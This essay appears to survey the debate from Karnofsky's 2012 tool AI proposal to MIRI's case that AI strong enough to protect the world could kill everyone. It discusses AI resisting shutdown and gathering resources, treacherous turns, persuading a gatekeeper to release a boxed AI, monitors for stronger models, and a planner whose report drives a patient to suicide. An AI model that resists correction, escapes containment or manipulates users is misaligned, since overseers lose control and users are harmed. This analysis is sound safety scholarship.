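# From Tool AI to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the argument that useful AI cannot be safely limited

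## The claim and the terms it uses

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across domains about as widely as humans can, or more widely. Some researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and fear that it could kill everyone. One group of researchers has argued for more than a decade that people cannot protect the world from dangerous AI by building another AI limited enough to be harmless. They claim that any AI strong enough to protect the world from a more dangerous AI would also be strong enough to kill everyone, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure it would not.

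The best-known defender of the claim is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was still called the Singularity Institute in 2012. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit that did mainly technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and has since turned to warning of the danger. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that developers could build AI as a tool that only displays options to people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, responded to Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster.

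### Agents, goals and alignment

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about some result. Theorists often describe an agent's goal with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses the standard example of an agent that scores each outcome by the number of paperclips in it. Such an agent must predict how many paperclips would follow from a given policy (a plan of action) and find a policy that gives a high number. The search for a high-scoring policy is called optimisation. If u(x) is the score of outcome x and P(x | π) is the probability that policy π leads to x, the agent looks for a π that makes the sum of P(x | π) · u(x) over all outcomes as large as possible.

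An AI can have a goal, in the sense used here, without having feelings. It only has to keep changing the world in ways that yield a particular long-term outcome. MIRI's *The Problem*, an overview of the organisation's case, uses the chess program Stockfish as its model. Stockfish plays to win against every opponent, changes its tactics at once when a move spoils its plan, and prepares many moves ahead. MIRI expects very capable AI to have goals because long tasks in an unpredictable world require this persistence. An AI that drops its objective at the first obstacle will not finish a large engineering project, and an AI that works around every obstacle may treat a person who interferes as another obstacle. This persistence is the source of the link between usefulness and danger, which Karnofsky's tool AI was an attempt to break.

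Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, or at least not to kill or disempower people. Yudkowsky asks for less than the word may suggest. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a digest of his 2022 list, reports that he would accept an AGI that did the necessary work with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Developers train a neural network by running an optimisation procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well. They do not write goals into the network, and training does not settle whether the finished system itself pursues that score. MIRI therefore distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI illustrates an inner failure with human evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, yet it produced creatures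 with a taste for sugar and fat, who went on to invent junk food.

An AI is corrigible if it does not resist when people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility would let developers survive a mistake about the AI's goal. According to the digest of Yudkowsky's list, MIRI tried to work out how to build a corrigible AI and failed.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, we cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent AI to see for itself that killing people is wrong. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether a fully rational or moral being could devote itself to counting grains of sand. He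 allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system, which may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that an agent that pursues paperclips exists somewhere among the possible designs. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them. Both forms concern what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out how easily a reader moves from "very few pairings of intelligence and motivation are impossible" to the much stronger claim that "all pairings are about equally likely". Orthogonality removes one reason for comfort, but estimating the probability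 that a particular training method will produce a bad goal requires separate evidence.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. An agent built to make paperclips has reason enough to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't make paperclips once it is off. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on gathering resources to keep checking that there really are 32, provided that checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued.

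The thesis has conditions that people often leave out. Bostrom says that an agent without an easy way to gain resources, or one that faces competitors of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile. A misaligned AI that cannot win may thus have good reason to cooperate, but only while those circumstances last. Bostrom warns that such an agent would change its behaviour at once if destroying humanity came to serve its goal better. MIRI compares testing a weak AI to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

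### The argument as premises

Suppose that a single number measures how capable an AI is. Let L, the lethal level, be the lowest capability at which a misaligned AI could kill everyone. Let U, the useful level, be the lowest capability at which an AI can make a real difference to whether humanity survives AI. An AI below L is passively safe: it is too weak to do great harm, whatever its goals. The argument then runs:

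1. U is at least L.
2. If people build an AI at or above L by present methods, alignment will very probably fail on the first critical try, the first time an AI runs at the lethal level, when nobody could correct the failure. (This is the difficulty premise.)
3. Therefore no AI built by present methods both helps and is safe.

The inference covers any AI. If its capability is below L, it is also below U, so it is harmless but makes no real difference. If its capability is at or above L, it may be able to help, but it is very probably misaligned and able to kill everyone. The conclusion keeps the qualifier "very probably" and is no more certain than the difficulty premise. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. The conclusion is also limited to AI built "by present methods", because MIRI expects that better ways of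 building AI exist in principle.

"Too weak to kill everyone, so too weak to protect" and "strong enough to protect, so strong enough to kill everyone" are logically equivalent, and the inequality between U and L expresses both. A person can accept this inequality without expecting anyone to die. People who expect disaster also rely on the difficulty premise and on instrumental convergence, which is supposed to show that an AI able to kill everyone would do it.

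The argument is urgent only if some developers will not stop below L, since otherwise nobody would need protection. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this assumption explicit in *On AGI Ruin*, which restates Yudkowsky's 2022 case as numbered premises. The assumption is that AGI will arrive more or less on schedule unless something stops it, and that within two years of the first group becoming able to build an unsafe AGI, five more groups will be able to do the same.

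Some invented numbers show how the thresholds work. Put capability on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and set L at 50.

| Capability of the AI | If U = 70 | If U = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Harmless, no real help | Harmless, no real help |
| 45 | Harmless, no real help | Harmless and useful |
| 60 | Potentially lethal, no real help | Potentially lethal, useful |
| 75 | Potentially lethal, useful | Potentially lethal, useful |

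If U is 70, no AI is both useful and passively safe, and an AI from 50 up to just under 70 could kill everyone without yet being capable enough to save anyone. If U is 40, every AI from 40 up to just under 50 is both useful and passively safe.

How much a ten-point safe range helps depends on how fast AI improves. The leading developers would have two years to use such AIs if they gain five points a year, but only a month if they gain ten points in a month. They must also know roughly where L is. A developer whose estimate could be off by ten points in either direction might believe it is within the safe range when it is already above it. The modest plan therefore requires U < L, but that may not be sufficient.

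The single scale is a simplification. Stockfish is far above any human at chess and threatens nobody, and MIRI expects weak AIs to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. An AI might therefore have the skills that help and lack the ones that kill. The digest of Yudkowsky's list argues that an AGI able to invent a cure for cancer might also be able to invent the means of human extinction, just as humans were smart enough to invent both chemotherapy and nuclear bombs. This analogy is suggestive at best, because humanity as a whole did both things, and it does not follow that any system capable of one is capable of the other. For the claim to hold, the skills that would protect the world must be so general that a lethal ability comes with them.

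### What counts as help

L is a fairly definite idea, even if nobody knows where it lies, but U isn't, because it depends on what the AI is supposed to do.

U depends on what counts as helping. If helping means speeding up alignment research, an AI far too weak to threaten anyone might do it by finding errors in proofs, writing code for experiments or suggesting ideas for people to test, in which case U is low. Helping could also mean making sure that no other project, anywhere, builds a lethal AI. Yudkowsky calls an action that achieves this a pivotal act. In Mowshowitz's restatement, every known pivotal act requires a powerful AGI, so U is high by this standard. Two people who agree on every fact about an AI can therefore disagree about whether it is useful, because they mean different things by helping.

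Both standards have some merit. The strict one keeps us from treating any contribution to a good cause as if it solved the problem. For example, an AI that makes mathematicians a little more productive doesn't change what other AI developers do. But the strict standard also assumes that one AI has to do the whole job, when many small contributions might together achieve what no single one could.

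How people deploy an AI also matters. MIRI grants that a superintelligence buried deep in the ground, with no network connection or human contact, could be harmless, but says it would also be useless. Burying it would therefore raise both L and U. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests other precautions: AI companies could guard their models better against theft, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could monitor stronger ones. Such measures would raise L by making it harder for an AI to kill everyone, but they need not make the AI much less useful, so they would leave U roughly unchanged. MIRI answers that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to succeed.

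### Three ways to reject the conclusion

The argument fails if there is a safe and useful range, with U below L, if people can protect the world without such a powerful AI, or if alignment at L is tractable.

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky puts U below L. Kraus leans the same way, saying it seems hard to rule out near-future AIs capable enough to produce useful insights about alignment and aligned enough not to murder people. The book's answer, as he reports it, is that an AI able to discover the needed techniques by itself would already be too smart and too dangerous to trust. That answer does not obviously apply to an AI that assists human researchers, which has a much easier job. Kraus also doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would be sure to win against billions of people and perhaps billions of other AIs. If he is right, L is higher than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

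There are two versions of the view that the world can do without such a powerful AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch proposes that humanity reach safety through multiple acts by multiple people and institutions instead of one decisive act. If weak AIs can contribute meaningfully to such a process, U is false. In the other version, governments stop the dangerous projects themselves, without using AI. The conclusion that no AI both helps and is safe still holds in this version, but humanity no longer depends on finding one. MIRI itself now takes this approach and calls for an international "off switch" for frontier AI development.

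Kraus questions the remaining premise, the difficulty premise, on two grounds. He objects to the analogy with evolution because no engineer could pause natural selection, test the results and make changes, as AI developers can. He also asks why there should be a sharp division between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs strong enough to be a point of no return. Without one, methods that worked on each generation might keep working on the next.

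The lower we set L, the easier it is to believe that U is at least L, but the harder it is to defend the difficulty premise. An AI only just able to kill everyone may be far short of superintelligence, and many of MIRI's reasons for thinking alignment so hard concern superintelligence, for example that it would make plans no human can check and inventions no human understands. Yudkowsky could reply that the decisive change comes when an AI first has a real opportunity to take over, however clever it is. This would support the premise only if the opportunity alone were enough to undo whatever alignment the developers had achieved before it.

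## Boxed AI, oracles and Karnofsky's tool AI, 2002 to May 2012

Long before Karnofsky wrote about tool AI, people had suggested limiting what an AI can do instead of getting its goals right. One suggestion was boxing, or restricting an AI's contact with the outside world. Another was the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. By 2008, Yudkowsky had rejected the idea that either was an easy solution. Karnofsky thought his own proposal avoided the objections.

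### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky's usual answer to boxing was that humans are not secure, so an AI much smarter than its keeper would talk the keeper into releasing it. In 2002 he tested this informally by playing the AI himself. He describes two games in a private text chat, where the only agreed rules were secrecy and a minimum of two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, could keep refusing to release him and would receive a small payment if he did. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July. Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that both let him out, McFadzean after about four hours. After people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, Yudkowsky played three more games. He won one, lost two and stopped.

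Nobody outside the games knows what Yudkowsky said, and he calls the results anecdotal evidence. The results weaken one argument for boxing, that determined people won't be persuaded because they can't imagine it happening. They don't show how often gatekeepers would yield or what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky also did not count it as a win if the gatekeeper merely accepted a complicated blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. That is a serious omission if the AI is supposed to be useful, because somebody will have to act on its output.

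### Oracles before tool AI

Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to the *Oracle AI* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. The usual argument for an oracle was that an AI that only answers questions needs no goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that it needs goals to direct its thinking, because it has to choose what to learn, which methods to use and which of countless possible answers to give. Answering "7:30" when someone asks you the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but you first had to buy the watch and, as an infant, learn to turn your head. An AI with a badly specified goal of answering questions might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions.

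Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to make an oracle affect the world only through its answers, in the way its programmers meant, though he didn't claim that an oracle was impossible. He saw this problem as part of building Friendly AI, the Singularity Institute's term for AI whose goals fit reasonably well with what humans want. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reached a broadly similar conclusion in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

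### Tallinn's three cases

Karnofsky worked out much of his alternative in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and major donor to the Singularity Institute. The exchange began with a phone call on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until 24 June (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted that concepts as vague as "friendly AI" would apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky asked why, if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, its designers can't make it report the results instead of acting on them.

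Tallinn worried about the calculation itself, since a powerful AI might turn the whole planet into computing hardware in order to find or check an answer. Karnofsky replied that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight just by running procedures that people understood on better hardware. They hadn't needed to rewrite their own code. Perhaps prediction would go the same way. Tallinn had not considered this possibility, and the next day he divided such limited oracles into three cases:

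1. The oracle is too weak to predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn says that it is then not really more powerful than its creators.
2. The oracle can predict the effects of such changes better than its developers can, and it makes them in order to gain still more power.
3. The oracle could improve itself but refrains, whether because of some protective mechanism or because it has no drive to do so.

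Karnofsky had the restrained oracle in mind, which Tallinn considered unstable because someone could connect it to a trivial "master program", a loop that queries the oracle for the best way to reach a goal and then carries out the answer. In his example, the loop repeatedly queries the oracle for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Together, the unintelligent loop and an oracle with no goal of its own make an agent that could kill everyone. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably, though not definitely, be enough to create this danger.

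These cases anticipate the later claim that an AI weak enough to be harmless is too weak to protect the world. The weak oracle is safe because it can't do much, while a powerful one is either already dangerous or could be made so by a short program. But Tallinn drew his line at the ability to self-improve, and he was asking whether AI would suddenly become much more powerful, not whether it could protect anyone. He came closer to the later claim on 26 May, when he suggested that Karnofsky's AI was either a narrow system, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial such as programming, or a full oracle that looked safe because they were imagining it at work in a narrow domain.

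On 13 June he asked whether people assisted by narrow AI could become powerful enough to delay or block the arrival of "true" AGI, for instance by making an all-controlling world government possible. This is close to asking whether a passively safe AI could make a pivotal act possible. Tallinn put the probability significantly below 50%, but not at zero. Karnofsky was much more optimistic, partly because he counted more things as success. A team with such an AI might build superweapons and stop everyone else's projects, or it might just study the Singularity Institute's own questions and quickly get further than the Institute had. A specialised AI that could only do philosophy, at a superhuman level, might be enough for the second.

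### A dangerous thing to own

On 13 May Karnofsky called a strong oracle "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He was more worried about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a goal like making paperclips. Later in his exchange with Tallinn, he added that the first reckless and unethical person to turn one on would probably win. He thought an oracle would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks.

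His oracle is therefore not passively safe. He expected it to be able to create all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, quite possibly without being able to improve its own method of prediction. Such an AI is above the lethal level on almost any definition. Karnofsky expected safety to come from the oracle's lack of a goal and from the user's character, so his strong oracle is not a counterexample to the claim that the useful level is at least as high as the lethal level. It challenges the difficulty premise instead, because developers would not have to align a system that isn't trying to achieve anything.

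At the end of the exchange, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's view as he understood it. On this view, barring other disasters, there was at least a 99% chance that the first AGI would be an oracle of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10%, and probably below 1% on further evidence. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for the total to reach 99%, and about 46% for it to reach 10%. Karnofsky said the restatement was close enough, but objected that any prediction can be rephrased as a long chain of conditions. He also thought it more likely that narrow AI would make the Institute's work irrelevant before AGI arrived, or that the whole framework was wrong.

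### Objection 1: a Friendly AI would probably end in disaster

Karnofsky's GiveWell had received repeated requests to assess the Singularity Institute. On 11 May 2012 he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. His first objection concerned the Institute's hope of designing and launching a Friendly AI. He asked readers to suppose that the Institute had built an extraordinarily powerful AGI and had a formal argument, which it believed was airtight, that the AGI's utility function was Friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. Karnofsky thought that if the Institute then switched the AGI on, there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be about as bad as with an unfriendly AI.

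Karnofsky admits that he has no tight argument for this figure. He quotes a comment by Wei Dai, who points out that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find an error in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky adds that the programmers might capture their chosen values correctly and find too late that the values themselves were catastrophic. The AGI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that appears only after the AGI has greatly changed its surroundings. His doubts rest on his view that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

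Here the critic himself asserts something close to the difficulty premise, including the idea of a first critical try. MIRI's leadership now gives a similar figure for human extinction, but under different conditions. Karnofsky's estimate assumes that someone launches an all-powerful agent, which he didn't think anyone had to do. In 2012 the Institute still hoped to develop a theory that would make such a launch safe, so Karnofsky was more pessimistic on this point.

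### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's alternative was tool AI, and his model for it was Google Maps. As he describes it, Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. If you don't like the route, you can change the settings and get another. He thought nearly all existing software worked like this or could easily do so. IBM's question-answering system Watson had acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

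Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results of A and other actions that would also score well. An agent instead executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can have the system report its results to the user instead of acting on them.

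Karnofsky had sketched such a program in his emails to Tallinn on 18 May 2011. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
1  score = make_scoring_rule(user_request)
2  for each action in possible_actions:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      value = score(outcome)
5      if value > best_value: best_value = value, best_action = action
6  report(best_action)
```

Line 1 turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky imagined a function that understands what a speaker wants about as well as a human listener does. Line 2 starts a loop through a fixed list of actions. For each action, line 3 uses a fixed set of data, larger than any person could process, to predict what would happen if someone took it. Line 4 scores the predicted outcome, and line 5 stores the action if its score is the highest so far. When the loop ends, line 6 breaks the highest-scoring action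 into parts and displays predictions for different times and circumstances.

Suppose the user asks for the fastest drive home, and the program predicts 42 minutes for one route, 35 for another and 51 for a third. It stores the first route, replaces it with the second and keeps the second after checking the third. Line 6 shows the stored route on a map. To turn the program into an agent, a programmer would replace "report" with "execute" and connect it to a car. Both versions find the action a that maximises u(f(a, D)), where f is the prediction and u the scoring rule. This is essentially the same search that a paperclip-making agent performs, except that it predicts a single outcome instead of weighing many by their probabilities. The tool optimises as much as the agent does and differs only in what it does with the result.

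Karnofsky thought only line 3 had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He expected programmers to work out how humans predict things and run the same method on better hardware. Line 3 was also the one that worried Tallinn. If the prediction function has to be good enough to make the whole program an AGI, he said, it hides every potential problem. He asked what would happen if someone gave the oracle an extremely hard problem, such as the open question of whether P equals NP, and what would guarantee that its computation had no harmful side effects.

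Karnofsky answered that a program can't compare actions unless it can estimate their consequences without performing them, and that computers calculate complicated formulas all the time without interfering in the world. That is a good answer for the program as written, since nothing in it acquires hardware or sends messages. But the sketch can't show whether anyone could get human-level prediction out of a function that behaves so simply. Yudkowsky also criticised the sketch in his own reply in 2012.

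### Why a tool would have no reason to deceive

An AI that chose its words for their effect on P would have a reason to deceive. A boxed AI with a goal might lie about a plan so that its keepers would carry it out. Karnofsky's tool uses P only to rank actions, then follows a separate instruction to present the ranking clearly. Neither step is an attempt to increase P in the real world. The tool could misunderstand a question and put the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone intentionally. He thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants anything.

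For the same reason, he denied that a tool was an oracle of the kind the Institute discussed. He had seen people describe an oracle either as an unfriendly AI held captive by its makers, or as an AI whose utility function makes it want to answer helpfully. The second kind might be as hard to design as a Friendly AI. He knew Yudkowsky's argument that an oracle needs goals to think, but he found it vague and didn't think it showed why a powerful optimisation process couldn't run the way Google Maps does.

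Tallinn had raised the related danger of asking for the wrong thing, where a plan satisfies the literal request but ruins something the user forgot to mention. Karnofsky replied in their emails that this is mainly a problem for an AI that brings outcomes about itself. A user who only receives a plan can look at its predicted effects, add a constraint and ask again. This helps, but only if the user notices what is wrong, which is easy with a driving route. A plan to cure every disease would have so many consequences that the display would have to summarise them, and even an accurate summary can leave out the one that matters.

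The argument also assumes that intelligence works in separable steps, so that a program lists and scores possible actions before it executes any of them. Karnofsky found this intuitive but said he was not highly confident of it. He added that if some route to AGI ruled out a tool mode, it would probably also rule out a carefully designed utility function, which would leave the Institute no better off than he was.

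### Using a tool to build a Friendly AI

Karnofsky thought a tool could help people build an agent safely, and might help so much that earlier work on Friendliness would no longer matter. Researchers could propose a utility function, ask the tool what an agent with that function would do, read the prediction and revise the function before launching anything. They could also see the tool's reasoning without fearing that it was misleading them. This would provide the testing he found missing from the Institute's plan.

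*Re: Passive AI*, a December 2005 mailing-list message, had already made a similar suggestion, which was to ask an oracle for advice on how to develop more ambitious AI. It also notes that the people allowed to ask the questions would be very powerful. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay objects to the boldest version of the idea, asking an oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, because an oracle that could answer must already contain a full solution to Friendly AI. Karnofsky's version requires less of the AI, because the tool only has to predict what will happen and people judge whether they like it. But the tool must still predict how a superintelligent agent would behave, so it would have to be very capable itself.

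Karnofsky's third objection to the Institute also raises the possibility that specialised tools, all much weaker than an AGI, will greatly improve people's ability to prepare for AGI before it exists. Unlike his argument for a tool-mode AGI, this one places the level of capability needed to help below the level that would be lethal, at least if helping means speeding up research.

### Self-improvement, data and the race for power

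Most people who discussed tool AI with Karnofsky gave one of three reasons for thinking that AGI would be an agent anyway. Some expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this process would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky answered that self-improving software had not led to many explosions in ability so far. He added that a tool could also take part in a process of improvement that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool. And he expected that any program able to improve its own general intelligence would already be strong enough to be extremely useful.

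In the emails, Karnofsky had supported this last point by noting that evolution shaped human prediction through millions of years of trial and error, which a computer could not repeat. Tallinn was unconvinced. He expected a non-human mind to find plenty of easy improvements, because evolution selected for the survival of genes, not clear thinking, it had poor materials, and human cognition is recent. He also pointed out that software teams are always short of programming talent and would be tempted to use a young AGI as a programmer. Karnofsky agreed that they would ask it for suggestions but doubted that they would let it act on its own.

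Another objection was that a tool needs data to score its options, and gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky's definition deals with this by treating the data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report what data it needs and why, and people can decide whether to collect it. Programmers might also allow it a few simple, safe actions, such as Google searches, and could drop some of the human checks in a particular domain once experience showed that those steps worked. This is a sensible way to extend trust, but each dropped check lets the system do a little more without anyone's approval, which makes it a little more like an agent.

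Finally, people told Karnofsky that developers would choose to build agents because they would be racing one another for power. Tallinn had made a version of this point in 2011, when he said that competing groups would want to cut the time their AI spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky did not deny that this could happen, but he argued that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would not use Friendliness theory either, since that would also slow the project down. He thought the appropriate response was security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents.

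This objection to the Institute's research has some force, but it implies that tool AI would not be enough by itself. A careful group that built a perfectly safe tool would still need some way to stop a less careful group from changing "report" to "execute".

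## The Singularity Institute's replies in 2012

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky on LessWrong in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), with contributions from Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, and Carl Shulman. He discussed only the proposal for tool AI and left most of Karnofsky's other criticisms to his colleagues. He called the tool a "planning oracle", an oracle that outputs plans and does not rewrite its own code, and so rejected Karnofsky's claim that a tool was not an oracle.

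### The same work inside

Karnofsky thought that people building a tool would have little use for Friendliness theory. Yudkowsky replied that a planning oracle and an agent differ much more on the outside than on the inside. He argued that both need a model of the world and some way to find the user within it. By analogy, he said, someone who has optimised sales for an orange company can do the same for a banana company.

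Yudkowsky means the skill of working out from a mathematical design what a machine built to it would do. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Yudkowsky says a specialist can see from the equations that AIXI would try to seize the channel that delivers its reward. It might also drop an anvil on its own head, because the equations define it as separate from the world it acts on.

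He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that didn't improve itself. If they could, they would need less of the mathematics of self-reference, but he would still hire mostly the same team. One commenter complained that the fruit analogy is circular, since everybody already knows that bananas and oranges sell in similar ways. That criticism seems fair to me, so the argument has to rest on the technical examples.

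### Why the search method matters

The tool Karnofsky sketches tries every possible action and keeps the best one. Google Maps can't try every possibility even for driving routes. Yudkowsky says he would start with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of partial routes, adds the distance covered by each so far (g) to an estimate of the distance remaining (h), and extends the route with the lowest total. If h never overestimates, A* finds the shortest route.

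If A* is too slow, a programmer can rank the partial routes by g + w·h, where w is a number above 1. The program then favours routes that already look close to the destination. It usually finishes sooner, but it may miss the fastest route and is guaranteed only to find one that takes at most w times as long. If w is 1.5 and the fastest drive home takes 40 minutes, the program could return a route that takes up to 60. The route it returns depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on the request to get home quickly.

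Yudkowsky's other example is the Rubik's Cube. We can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns will do, but we cannot perfectly measure how far a scrambled cube is from a solved one. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. It was still not possible to find the shortest solution for every position. Perfect prediction and a perfect scoring rule are therefore not enough to find the best plan. An AGI's answer to a hard question would depend on the goal and on which plans its search could easily generate.

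This corrects Karnofsky, who thought prediction was the only part of his sketch that needed a major advance. It is less clear how much danger it adds. A drive that takes 57 minutes instead of 40 doesn't hurt anyone. The search method matters for safety when many plans score about equally well but differ in ways that the user forgot to score. Yudkowsky shows that the goal alone doesn't determine the answer, but not that the rest of the program will push the answer towards something harmful.

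He also used the cube to argue against Karnofsky's hope of running the human method of prediction on faster hardware. People can't find 20-move solutions by ordinary planning, so they studied the puzzle's structure, invented a better algorithm and ran it on a cluster of computers. An oracle that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. A commenter objected that automated theorem provers had already found results that humans hadn't, without doing anything like human research. That is a good reason not to generalise from the cube to every hard problem, although theorem provers are far less general than a tool that can plan in any field.

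### Four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky calls four components of Karnofsky's tool "magical", meaning only that nobody has said how they work. These components have to understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without trying all of them, and explain the chosen plan to the user.

Karnofsky had treated the explanation as something to display, like a route on a map. Yudkowsky's counterexample was Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. The full explanation for one of its recommended pawn moves would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. He also imagined an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. In his view in 2012, people could not even check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

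Karnofsky relied on the user to inspect a plan before anyone acted on it, so users who have to take plans on trust lose most of that protection. One commenter pointed out that human designers had worked out how to show a driving route to a driver. A general tool would have to work out for itself how to present plans in fields its designers had never thought about.

### The cheapest cure

Yudkowsky thought the natural remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, would create a new problem because the program would then have to score what happens in the user's mind. He illustrated this with an example from the LessWrong commenter Viliam_Bur.

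A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts how the patient would react to each report it could give. One report says that the patient won't get rid of the disease and will soon die, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. The program predicts that the patient will believe the report and commit suicide. This report scores at least as well as any real cure, because the disease will be gone, the treatment will have cost nothing and the prediction will have come true.

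A commenter suggested forbidding the program to use predictions that come true only because somebody hears them. Another replied that any useful plan is a prediction of this kind, since a treatment works only if the patient hears of it and takes it. Nor does it help to change what the program scores:

| What the program scores | What it may report | How this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient's beliefs are accurate | A prediction of death that leads to the death | The patient is correctly informed, and dies |
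| Whether the outcome is good, as the program defines it | A falsehood that gets the patient to bring about that outcome | The patient can't judge the plan, and the definition may be wrong |
| Whether the patient is happy | Whatever will persuade the patient to take drugs | The patient is happy but not cured |

To combine the three scores, the designers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better outcome and what makes an outcome better, which would again require them to specify human values.

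But the example assumes that the program chooses its report for the effect it will have on the patient, whereas Karnofsky's tool would use a fixed procedure to display the best treatment. Yudkowsky's objection therefore depends on whether a fixed procedure could explain a plan that no human could have invented. He thought this would at least be hard, but he didn't claim that it was impossible or that any particular failure was certain.

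### Karnofsky's AIXI proposal

In the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky tried to make the disagreement more precise. He asked readers to suppose somebody had found an efficient approximation of AIXI. Their program would calculate the best policy, and fixed algorithms would print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. The program would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would adjust the program until its policies looked safe and desirable, and then carry them out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the program had produced such policies reliably. Karnofsky claimed this was better than working out a theory of Friendliness first, because developers could learn from experiments.

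Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can't represent the kind of goal Karnofsky wanted to give it. Its equation scores expected inputs, such as a signal from a reward button, not the state of the outside world. AIXI might predict those inputs by modelling atoms, cellular automata or something nobody would recognise, so its programmers couldn't point to the part of the model that represents cancer patients and ask for them to be healthy. He described this as an unsolved problem even for a very simple universe and a computer with unlimited computing power.

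He also doubted that a fixed algorithm could answer questions about a plan's effects. Suppose two plans would get your grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program with no information about the value of music might describe both plans in the same way. A plan has far too many effects to list, so the program needs information about which ones people care about.

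I think this is Yudkowsky's best argument in the exchange, because it applies even to a tool that never tries to influence anybody. Any summary leaves things out, and how good it is depends on what it omits. But a tool could still be less dangerous than an agent, because a user who suspects that something is missing can ask another question before anyone carries out the plan, whereas an agent may already have acted.

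A commenter thought AIXI would be easier to inspect than Yudkowsky allowed, because people could read the programs it uses for prediction or look at samples of the futures it expects. For instance, an AIXI that was given all of Wikipedia as input could produce likely future versions of Wikipedia, which would reveal a good deal about the consequences of a policy.

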